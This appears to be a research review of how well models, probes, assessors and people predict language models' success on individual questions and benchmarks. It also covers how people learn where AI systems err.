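If a model has little special knowledge of itself, a predictor of its success can also learn from other models' results. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on graded answers from eight models and called the result a Generalized Correctness Model. When shown the answers, it reached an AUC of 0.890 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.865 for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 0.857 and 0.811 for predictors trained only on the answers of the model in question. It also predicted Qwen3 8B's success better than a copy of Qwen3 8B trained on its own record did (0.867 against 0.835).

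The general predictor had the advantage of training on about eight times as many marked answers as any single-model predictor, because the researchers matched its training set to those of all eight combined. But it also did well on models whose results were not in its training data. For Phi-3 mini, its AUC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that model's results. For Qwen3 32B, the two predictors' AUCs were equal.

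Much of the general predictor's skill seems to come from judging answers rather than from information about the model that wrote them. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name lowered the AUC from 0.852 to 0.847. When given only the question, the general predictor was still about two percentage points more accurate than the single-model predictors, which suggests that the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

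The predictor's skill, apart from its calibration, also carried over to a different test. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the general predictor trained on MMLU matched the AUC of a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself. Its average calibration error was 10.5 points, but correcting its probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 3.1.

### Evidence of private knowledge about facts

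Models' tendency to fail the same questions could also hide self-knowledge. If two models usually succeed and fail together, one can use its own chance of success to predict the other's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this effect in *Masked by Consensus*.

The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's activations on the same question. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so the researchers tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

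On those questions, a model's own activations were better predictors of its success at recalling facts in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they gave no advantage on mathematics. The advantage on facts appeared only after the network's early layers and grew in the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the later layers reflect whether the model has retrieved the fact. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on the problem itself, which any model can read.

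The advantage is small. In a second analysis, which added the larger Qwen3 32B, the advantage on TriviaQA was 0.015 to 0.034 AUC, averaged over the layers. The reported figures imply that the self-probes reached an AUC of only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions, which is close to chance.

The test also puts the outsider's probe at a disadvantage. That probe was trained on all the questions, where the outsider's own likely success is a good sign that the other model will succeed. On the selected questions, the two models always have opposite results, so the same sign is misleading. That alone could give the self-probe an advantage. However, the outsider's probe had the same disadvantage in mathematics and did as well as the self-probe or better, so the disadvantage probably doesn't fully explain the result on factual questions.

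Together, the two studies suggest that models have some private information about which facts they can recall, but that it hardly improves forecasts on an ordinary mix of questions. None of these tests used the leading models of 2026.

### What would decide the question

A fair test would compare a model with an outsider of equal general ability. Both would see the same questions and learn from the same number of the model's marked answers. The researchers would record how often many other models solve each question, then check whether the model's activations improve the forecast among questions that are equally hard for those models. This would correct for shared difficulty without selecting questions on which the outsider's own success is a misleading guide to the model's. Each model should also attempt every question several times, because a single attempt can succeed or fail by luck.

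Even if a model predicted its own success clearly better than other predictors did, that wouldn't show how it makes its predictions. For example, it might have learned in training that it is bad at the dates of minor battles, and predict failure on all such questions without checking whether it can recall the particular date. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate reports are often not enough to establish introspection, and that researchers also need evidence that the report and the behaviour share a cause.

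Ashuach and colleagues propose an experiment that could supply part of this evidence. Researchers would alter the activations that predict successful recall and see whether the model's accuracy changes. They could also ask the model for its forecast. If accuracy and forecast rose and fell together, that would be good evidence that the forecast depends on the process that produces the answer. If only accuracy changed, the model would more likely be relying on a general sense of its strengths, which an outsider could learn from its past results.

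## Who does better when people and machines make the same forecast?

A person, an assessor and the evaluated model can each give a probability that the model will answer a question correctly, so their forecasts would be simple to compare. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for individual questions, but researchers have compared people and machines at forecasting whole results, such as which of two research ideas will score better on a set of benchmarks.

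### What a fair contest needs

People and machines can be compared fairly only if they forecast the same items for the same model. The best automated assessors on PredictaBoard reached an AUC near 0.7, and people who read GPT-3.5's explanations reached 0.59. Those figures come from different exams and different models, so much of the gap could be due to the questions.

A fair comparison also requires that people and programs have the same information. Someone who has read the model's answer can check it, and a program that reads the model's internal probabilities has evidence that no user sees.

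Giving people and machines the same past results is harder. An assessor is trained on thousands of marked answers from the model it predicts, while players of Carlini's game had only their own experience of GPT-4. Knowing just the model's overall accuracy can correct a forecaster's overconfidence. In a fair contest, both sides would see the same marked answers, or researchers would at least report how many each side had.

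People and machines must also be scored by the same rule, and the rule must suit the way people answer. Many of the forecasts in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment were exactly 100%. Under log loss, a single failure on one of those problems would give people an infinite penalty, and the machine would win. The Brier score avoids this because it limits the penalty for any one forecast.

Finally, studies should compare both sides with a forecaster who knows only the base rate, because even the more accurate side may do no better than a constant guess, as happened with the Zurich students' forecasts of the AI's lunar landings.

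### How close the existing studies come

On the questions that Steyvers and colleagues gave to both readers and models, the models' internal confidence predicted correctness better than the readers did, but it was based on information the readers didn't have.

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe on a model's activations to predict which competition problems the model would solve. The probe predicted this better than human difficulty labels did. But those labels came from students solving the problems, not from people forecasting how a model would do on them. The probe had also learned from the model's past answers.

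In *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, human ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. Models rated their confidence and the difficulty and feasibility of each prediction, while people rated only difficulty and feasibility. Models were more accurate on questions that people rated as easier and more feasible. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison on individual questions, although people rated the questions rather than the chance that a particular model would answer correctly.

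| Study | From people | From a machine | Conditions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | Probability for each of 28 tasks | Nothing | No machine forecast, no base-rate baseline |
| Dreyfuss and Raux | Probability for ChatGPT on school mathematics | Nothing | No machine forecast |
| Pacchiardi and colleagues | Nothing | Assessor's probability for each exam question | No human forecast |
| Zhou and colleagues (ADeLe) | Nothing | Assessor's probability from demand ratings | No human forecast |
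| Barkan and colleagues | Nothing | Model's own probability for each programming task | No human forecast |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Probability after reading the answer | Model's internal confidence | Different information, no base-rate baseline |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Difficulty, from students' results | Probe trained on the model's answers | No human forecast, different information and past data |
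| *SciPredict* | Ratings of difficulty and feasibility | Model's self-reports | Ratings instead of forecasts of success |

Human difficulty therefore predicted less accurately than a probe trained on the model's results, but human ratings were more accurate than self-reports. The probe's access to past results may explain the difference, but this is only a guess because the two studies differ in so many other ways.

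### Which of two research ideas will work better?

Past results clearly mattered in a contest to predict the results of AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and their results from conference papers. The task was to predict which idea in each pair did better on more benchmarks. Their system searched for related papers and used a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs. They tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's June 2024 knowledge cutoff.

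The human forecasters were 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. About two thirds had published on their assigned topic. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each forecast and together covered 45 pairs. The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts.

| Forecaster | Right, out of 45 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 35% to 63% |
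| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% | 45% to 73% |
| Language-model system | 29 | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |

The system got seven more pairs right than the experts' majority. Whether that difference is statistically significant depends on the number of pairs that only one of them got right. If there were nine or fewer such pairs, the difference would be significant at the 5% level. If their errors were unrelated, there would be about 23 such pairs, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a fifth of the time. The system led the best experts by only two pairs, which is no evidence of a difference.

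Wen and colleagues treat the 60.0% as a ceiling for human performance because they picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the results. But selecting this way would also raise the score of people who were only guessing. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people tossing coins would get 6.2 right on average, or 69%. People who tend to agree with each other would gain less from the selection, but the experts did not agree much. Each expert's answer matched the majority 75.1% of the time, and coin-tossers would match their own majority 69% of the time because each one's vote counts towards it. The experts may have real skill at this, but it doesn't show on these 45 pairs.

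The pairs may also have been unusually hard. The system got 77% right on the full test, well above its score against the experts.

The comparison favored the system, which had learned from 6,000 marked pairs, while the experts had none to learn from. Without that training, GPT-4.1 scored only 51.9%, even with the same paper search, so most of the system's advantage came from past results. Experts might also have done better after studying a few hundred marked pairs, but nobody has tried this.

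The scoring favoured the experts in one respect. Each model saw every pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and a change of answer counted as an error. A model that guessed independently each time would therefore be right on only 25% of pairs. Scores near 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as random guessing, may thus reflect some skill, and the system's 64.4% may understate its lead over the experts.

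Always picking the newer idea would be a good baseline, since researchers seldom publish a method that loses to older ones. The system's accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won, so it was not simply doing this. It was less accurate when surface features were misleading. Across 289 features that a language model had proposed, its accuracy averaged 81.3% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it didn't.

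Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which it can't have seen in training. It got 21 right, or 63.6%, with an interval from 47% to 78%. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so a forecaster who always chose the new idea, or always chose the existing method, might have done as well.

### What will a model score on a new benchmark?

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked forecasters to predict the benchmark score itself, on a scale from 0 to 100. Forecasters read a description of the benchmark and of how researchers ran the test, but did not see the benchmark's name or any of its questions. The paper's collection, PRECOG, holds 2,290 results from published papers. Most of those from 2025 are GPT-4o scores, and the rest are largely GPT-4 scores.

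Six graduate students and a professor, all working on language or machine learning, made 20 forecasts each. GPT-5 forecast the same results from the same descriptions.

| Forecaster | Average error, in points | Correlation with actual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the actual scores, every time | 21.7 | None |
| Seven researchers | 19.6 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 13.6 | 0.69 |

This comparison meets more of the conditions than any other described here. The researchers and GPT-5 forecast the same items from the same text and were scored the same way. The baseline was demanding because it used the average of the results, which no forecaster could have known in advance. The researchers beat it by about 10%, and GPT-5 beat it by 37%. If the 140 human forecasts were independent, the gap between the researchers and GPT-5 would be about four standard errors. The forecasts came from only seven people,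 so the true uncertainty is larger, but the result is much firmer than the one for research ideas.

The numbers also suggest what the researchers lacked. If scores and errors are roughly bell-shaped, forecasts with correlation r can at best reach an average error of about

lowest average error = baseline error × √(1 − r²)

For the researchers, this is 21.7 × 0.917, or 19.9 points, and they scored 19.6, so shifting or rescaling their forecasts would hardly have helped. They were reasonably calibrated but not good enough at telling easy benchmarks from hard ones.

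GPT-5 may have forecast better than the seven people because it can draw on more past benchmark scores than they can remember. It is less likely to have done better by memorizing the particular results. Park and colleagues collected 79 results from papers that had just appeared in September 2025 and asked for forecasts before search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5's average error on these results was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for always guessing the average score.

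Other programs did much worse. On the 2025 results, two methods that learned from embeddings of the descriptions improved on the average score by 7% to 8%, and Qwen3-32B, an open model, by 15%. People's 10% improvement falls between these figures, although they forecast a smaller set of results.

GPT-5 needed no special training, but the models that Wen and colleagues tested did not succeed without it. A difference between the tasks could explain this. Benchmarks range from nearly trivial to nearly impossible, so a general sense of difficulty helps a lot. Two ideas from the same paper are tested on the same benchmarks, so the forecaster has to know which method is better.

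General forecasting skill probably accounts for little of GPT-5's lead. Experienced forecasters and AI systems now perform about equally well on questions about world events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. An AI system also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, in September 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times). However, the researchers in the PRECOG contest were not practised forecasters, and Park and colleagues accept that training might have improved their performance.

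### How well do people forecast benchmark progress?

Forecasting the best score that any model will reach by some date adds another unknown, because the model may not exist yet. People's early forecasts were far too low. In 2021, forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to be 12.7% in mid-2022, but it was 50.3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results on MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July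 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then.

Over all 38 questions with known outcomes in the same tournament, individual participants did no better than two simple automated rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules suited many of the questions, which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. But assuming no change would have worked very badly for forecasting MATH.

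Experts were too cautious again in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out beneath the post that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast by solving five problems, about three more than the experts had forecast for 2026.

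Another group did better over the same year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. The last column of the table shows the gain implied by the median forecast divided by the actual gain.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Actual score | Share of actual gain forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
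| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

Three of the starting scores include o3's results, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open, so some people forecast from lower scores. Even so, the median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

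These forecasters were mostly junior people working in AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. They may have done well because they expected fast progress in what turned out to be an unusually fast year. But survey respondents who expected that milestone to come later were about as accurate. Expecting fast progress can also cause errors. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff ranked in the top tenth overall, but each had their worst result on a benchmark where they had predicted too much progress.

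In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. Matching the median of 421 people is therefore much harder for a machine than matching a typical forecaster.

### Too confident about answers, too cautious about progress

Readers of model answers tend to believe too many of them, while experts have often underestimated future models. These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, and a reader gives each answer an 80% chance of being right. The reader then predicts that next year's best model will score 85%, and it scores 95%. The reader has overestimated the current model by 20 points and underestimated the next one by 10.

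"Overconfident" also has two meanings here, expecting too much of a model and being too sure of any forecast, high or low. The superforecasters gave a gold medal a 2.3% chance, which was pessimistic about AI and overconfident in the second sense.

The two judgements also rest on different evidence. A reader sees a fluent answer, which makes success look likely. Someone forecasting progress sees the current score, which is often low, and may reason from how hard the questions look. For example, several forecasters who explained their low Cybench forecasts cited the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend. This resembles projection, since they took difficulty for people as a sign that models would improve slowly.

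The choice of questions probably exaggerates both errors. Experiments on single answers include an unusually large share of wrong answers, which makes readers seem too trusting. Questions about progress usually concern benchmarks that models still fail, so forecasts tend to be low. A forecast of 14% can be too high by at most 14 points but too low by as many as 86, so the largest errors are nearly all underestimates.

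The findings would conflict if the same people overestimated a model's ability and also underestimated its benchmark score, but nobody seems to have asked the same people both questions. The participants also differed. Online workers and students judged most of the answers, while experts and practised forecasters made most of the predictions about progress.

### An experiment that would settle the item-level question

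The researchers would start with about 2,000 new questions, 200 from each of ten kinds of work that people bring to chatbots. They would draw the questions from real requests with answers that can be graded, regardless of whether models fail on them. Two people would check every answer key. The researchers would then have a leading model and a cheaper one attempt each question ten times to measure how much of the outcome is chance.

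The forecasters would be ordinary users, people who do the kind of work being tested, an assessor, a second language model, and the evaluated model itself. Each would see the question but no answer, the evaluated model's base rate for that kind of work, and its marked results on either 20 or 200 other questions of the same kind. Another assessor would be trained on thousands of results to show how well an assessor could forecast with more data.

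If five people forecast each question and each person forecasts 40 questions, one group under one condition needs 250 people. The two human groups under both conditions would need 1,000 people for each evaluated model. A study this large is feasible, since Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people about ChatGPT's chances of answering correctly in a single experiment.

The researchers would pay people according to their Brier scores and report how much each forecaster improves on the base rate for that kind of task. They would calculate AUC separately for each kind of task, so that forecasters get no credit for knowing that legal questions are harder than spelling. They would also score people individually and in groups of five, because the average of several forecasts is usually more accurate than the individual forecasts.

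Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.014 for an AUC of 0.65 on 2,000 questions if the model answers 70% of them correctly. A difference of 0.05 in AUC between people and an assessor would then be easy to detect. The standard error would roughly double for a model that is right 95% of the time, so testing the strongest models would take harder questions or many more of them.

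People may well forecast better than the assessor when only 20 past results are available, because the assessor can learn little from so few and people already know what the questions mean. With thousands of results, the assessor should do better. The most useful finding would be roughly how many results the assessor needs to overtake people, since a company with a new model and a hundred marked answers needs to know whether to ask its staff or train an assessor. The researchers should also combine people's forecasts with those of the assessor trained on thousands of results. If the combined forecasts are more accurate on new questions than that assessor's alone, people know something about the model's failures that the assessor hasn't learned from the model's past answers.

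## Can people learn, or be helped, to predict models better?

People who have seen 200 of a model's marked answers should predict its success better than people who have seen 20, but only if they can find a pattern in the additional 180. If practice or a short lesson helps people predict as well as an assessor, they had only lacked information, and the model's errors followed a pattern simple enough to remember, such as failing on sums of more than 20 digits. If good teaching doesn't help, the pattern may be too complex to apply in one's head, as an assessor's weights for several hundred embedding numbers would be.

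A failed lesson is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the lesson may have been poor. Most of the experiments also measure how well a person and a model perform together, instead of asking the person to predict whether the model will be right. Someone who correctly expects the model to fail may still score badly because they have no better answer.

### Learning the errors of a simple machine

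Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn a system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and wrong. The researchers used a game so that they could set the boundary. Workers from Mechanical Turk watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI called Marvin labelled each one defective or not. A worker who accepted Marvin's label gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Pressing a "compute" button instead gave the correct label but no money. The researchers had defined defects at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects themselves and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin erred.

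In one version, Marvin mislabelled every small circle and nothing else. One worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The worker began overriding Marvin on all small circles only after another loss on a red one. Most of this worker's mistakes came before round 45. Scores were lower when Marvin's errors followed two rules, such as mislabelling red squares and small circles, and generally fell as the number of visible features increased.

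Randomness also made the boundary harder to learn. In three versions, Marvin was wrong about 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and about no others. The share of workers choosing the best action rose to 100% during these games. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, and the share stayed close to 50%.

The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Accepting a label earns money on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. When it is right on 85% of the objects outside the rule, accepting one of those labels earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it never errs there. A worker who knew the rule perfectly would then lose little by pressing the button every time, so the choices don't reliably show who had learned it. The 100% figure probably overstates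 how well people learned. Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which would also remove people who had tried and failed to learn.

Language models resemble the fourth version, because they fail more often on hard items but also on some easy ones. A written question also has far more features than a coloured shape. Feedback quickly improved people's estimates in the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, but people were estimating scores on whole sets of questions. Seven years after the Marvin game, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes research comparing patterns of AI errors as scarce.

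### Teaching people where an AI fails

A program can search for the pattern and then teach it to people. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, start from records of how people do a task alone and when they rely on an AI's advice. Their program turns each item into an embedding and looks for groups of similar items on which people trust the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group in words. The program finds items outside the group that fit the description and items inside the group that don't, and uses them to improve the description.

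In each lesson, a person tries an example, sees the AI's answer and learns who was right. The person then reads the rule for the whole group of examples, sees how accurate people and the AI are on that group, and can look through more examples.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs with help from an image-recognition program. In the other, they answered MMLU questions after seeing GPT-3.5's answer and a one-sentence explanation. Whenever an item fell into one of the groups, some participants also saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI.

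| Who answered, and with what help | Traffic lights, % correct | MMLU questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| With AI, after practice and feedback only | 80.4 | Not tested |
| With AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| With AI and recommendations | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| With AI and recommendations, after lessons | 79.9 | 73.7 |

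The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, a significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). Practice and feedback without the written rules did not produce a significant gain, so the paper suggests that the rules may have taught people something extra. But the two kinds of training differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so practice and feedback could account for most of the 5.4-point gain.

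The lessons had no measurable effect on the MMLU questions, but GPT-3.5's errors may still have been simple enough to learn. A rule to ignore the AI on some group of questions helps only if people answer those questions more accurately than the AI does, and people were 20 points less accurate than GPT-3.5 overall. All participants had also read a card giving the AI's accuracy overall and on particular kinds of item, so even those who had no lessons knew something about where it failed.

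People could still have done much better by judging, question by question, whether to trust their own answer or GPT-3.5's. If their errors and GPT-3.5's were unrelated, a perfect choice between the two answers would have been right 87% of the time. Rules about groups of questions can't achieve that, because they lead to the same choice for every question in a group.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants had to describe a simulated AI's weak areas themselves. Only half described them accurately, and that half did significantly better at the task, but this may be because careful participants were better at both. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) also proposes giving users written descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases, although Mozannar and colleagues note that its AI models were simulated.

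### Showing people a forecast

Showing people the recommendations is close to showing them an assessor's prediction. Without lessons, the recommendations were associated with a rise of 4.2 points on traffic lights and a fall of 5.2 points on MMLU. Neither difference was significant after correction (p = 0.206 and 0.101), so the results are compatible with no effect on either task. However, participants took about six seconds longer on each MMLU question.

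Advice to use or ignore the AI gives a user less information than a probability. It also hides the comparison the user has to make between the AI's chance of being right and their own. Mozannar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted whether someone's income exceeded a certain level. Participants did better when they saw the estimated confidence of both the AI and the human. The task didn't involve a language model's answers, but the result suggests that an assessor's forecast might be more useful beside an estimate of the user's own chance of being right.

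### Letting people write the rules

People may learn more about a system by looking for its reliable areas themselves. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had 240 crowdworkers choose keywords for moderating online comments. For most of them, a comment would be flagged as abusive only if it contained one of their keywords and a classifier also judged it abusive. These workers could search for a word and see the classifier's verdicts, but not whether the verdicts were right. For a comparison group, every comment containing one of their keywords would be flagged.

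The classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments. Half of the workers used it on Wikipedia comments and half on Reddit comments, where it was much less accurate. On both sites, adding the workers' keywords to the classifier raised the share of reported comments that were actually abusive. The combination also did better than the simpler filter on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit.

The improvement over the classifier alone doesn't require knowing where the classifier fails. Suppose a classifier always flags 80% of abusive comments and 5% of harmless ones. If 10% of all comments are abusive, 64% of the comments it flags are abusive. If 60% of the comments containing a certain insult are abusive, 96% of the comments it flags in that group are abusive. A worker can therefore improve the results just by knowing which words are insulting.

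Seeing the classifier's verdicts may even have misled some workers. One common swear word was a good sign of abuse on Wikipedia but a poor one on Reddit. More than half of the Reddit workers who saw verdicts chose it, but it wasn't among the comparison group's ten most popular choices. Highlighting the words behind each verdict didn't improve the rules. A list of the words that most often influenced the classifier helped people write rules faster, but the rules were, if anything, slightly worse.

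### Do explanations help people predict the next answer?

A chatbot's explanations might teach users how it will answer related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, GPT-4 answered "no".

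Counterfactual simulatability is the ability to make such predictions from an explanation. Chen and colleagues had language models write related yes-or-no questions, and asked people which answer, if any, the explanation implied. They measured precision, the share of those implied answers that matched the model's actual answers. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It differed little between models reasoning before they answered and justifying their answers afterwards.

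No one made these predictions without seeing an explanation, so these percentages are hard to interpret. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a person who ignored the explanation and always predicted the true answer might have done nearly as well.

Among explanations of the same question, those that people found more plausible were not noticeably more precise (the correlation was 0.012). Chen and colleagues conclude that training models on human approval may not make their explanations more useful for prediction. However, this result isn't strong evidence against a link, because each explanation's precision was estimated from about a dozen questions at most.

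Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison. Their participants saw a question and a model's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered question, with and without an explanation. One original question asked whether a cheetah could outrun a car, for instance, and the altered one asked about a sports car. Explanations improved predictions by both people and language models. (*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to study different forms of explanation.)

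For language models acting as predictors, the average gain was about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may come from guessing more often. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker predictor scored only 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. These predictors could conclude that the answer didn't allow an inference instead of guessing, and the score presumably counted that as a failure. The human participants guessed every time, so this shouldn't affect their improvement. But the models they predicted were versions of GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

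Results with newer models are less encouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models, up to Claude Opus 4.8, to predict unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations by Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not help the predictors. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations helped five predictor models, but mainly with decisions based on tables of facts. Neither result shows whether the explanations would help people.

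Predicting what a model will answer is also different from predicting whether it will be right. Someone who knows a model will answer "yes" can tell whether that is right only if they know the correct answer.

### Changing the model instead

Developers could also make models whose errors are easier to learn. Bansal and colleagues recommend simple error boundaries and errors that are less random, even if the model becomes slightly less accurate. Results from their game suggest that such boundaries help people, but they didn't build a real model with one. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* goes further and argues that developers should put predictability before performance, which is also a proposal rather than a tested method.

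Researchers have tested one version of this remedy for model updates. Suppose an old model gets 80 of 100 items right, and a user relies on it for exactly those 80. A new model gets 85 right but fails on 10 of the old 80. The new model is more accurate, but the user now accepts ten wrong answers instead of none. In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that such an update can make a person and an AI perform worse together. They also trained models with an added penalty for new errors on items the old model got right. People who have learned where a language model fails face the same problem whenever its developer replaces it.

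A developer could similarly add an extra penalty for errors on items that people find easy. The invented "sloping" model from the discussion of difficulty concordance gets 80% of items right on the easiest of five levels, falling to 20% on the hardest. If the penalty changed its success rates to 99%, 80%, 45%, 15% and 5%, the model would get 244 of the 500 items right instead of 250, but a user who gave it only the 100 items on the easiest level would see one error instead of 20. None of the experiments above tested whether training can shift a language model's errors in this way.

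Training a model to decline questions it can't answer correctly would leave users with less to predict, but the model would have to predict its own failures. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested a version of this using instructions instead of training, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was still wrong on most of the questions it chose to answer.

Imperfect self-prediction also limits how many errors a model can avoid by declining to answer. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and predicts its own success with an AUC of 0.75, about what Xiao and colleagues found for large models that saw only the question. If its forecasts for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, declining the 20 questions with the lowest forecasts would avoid about 9 of its 20 errors and lose 11 right answers. The error rate among the remaining answers would fall from 20% to about 14%. Users might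 also find the remaining errors harder to foresee, because they would be on questions the model had rated itself more likely to answer correctly.
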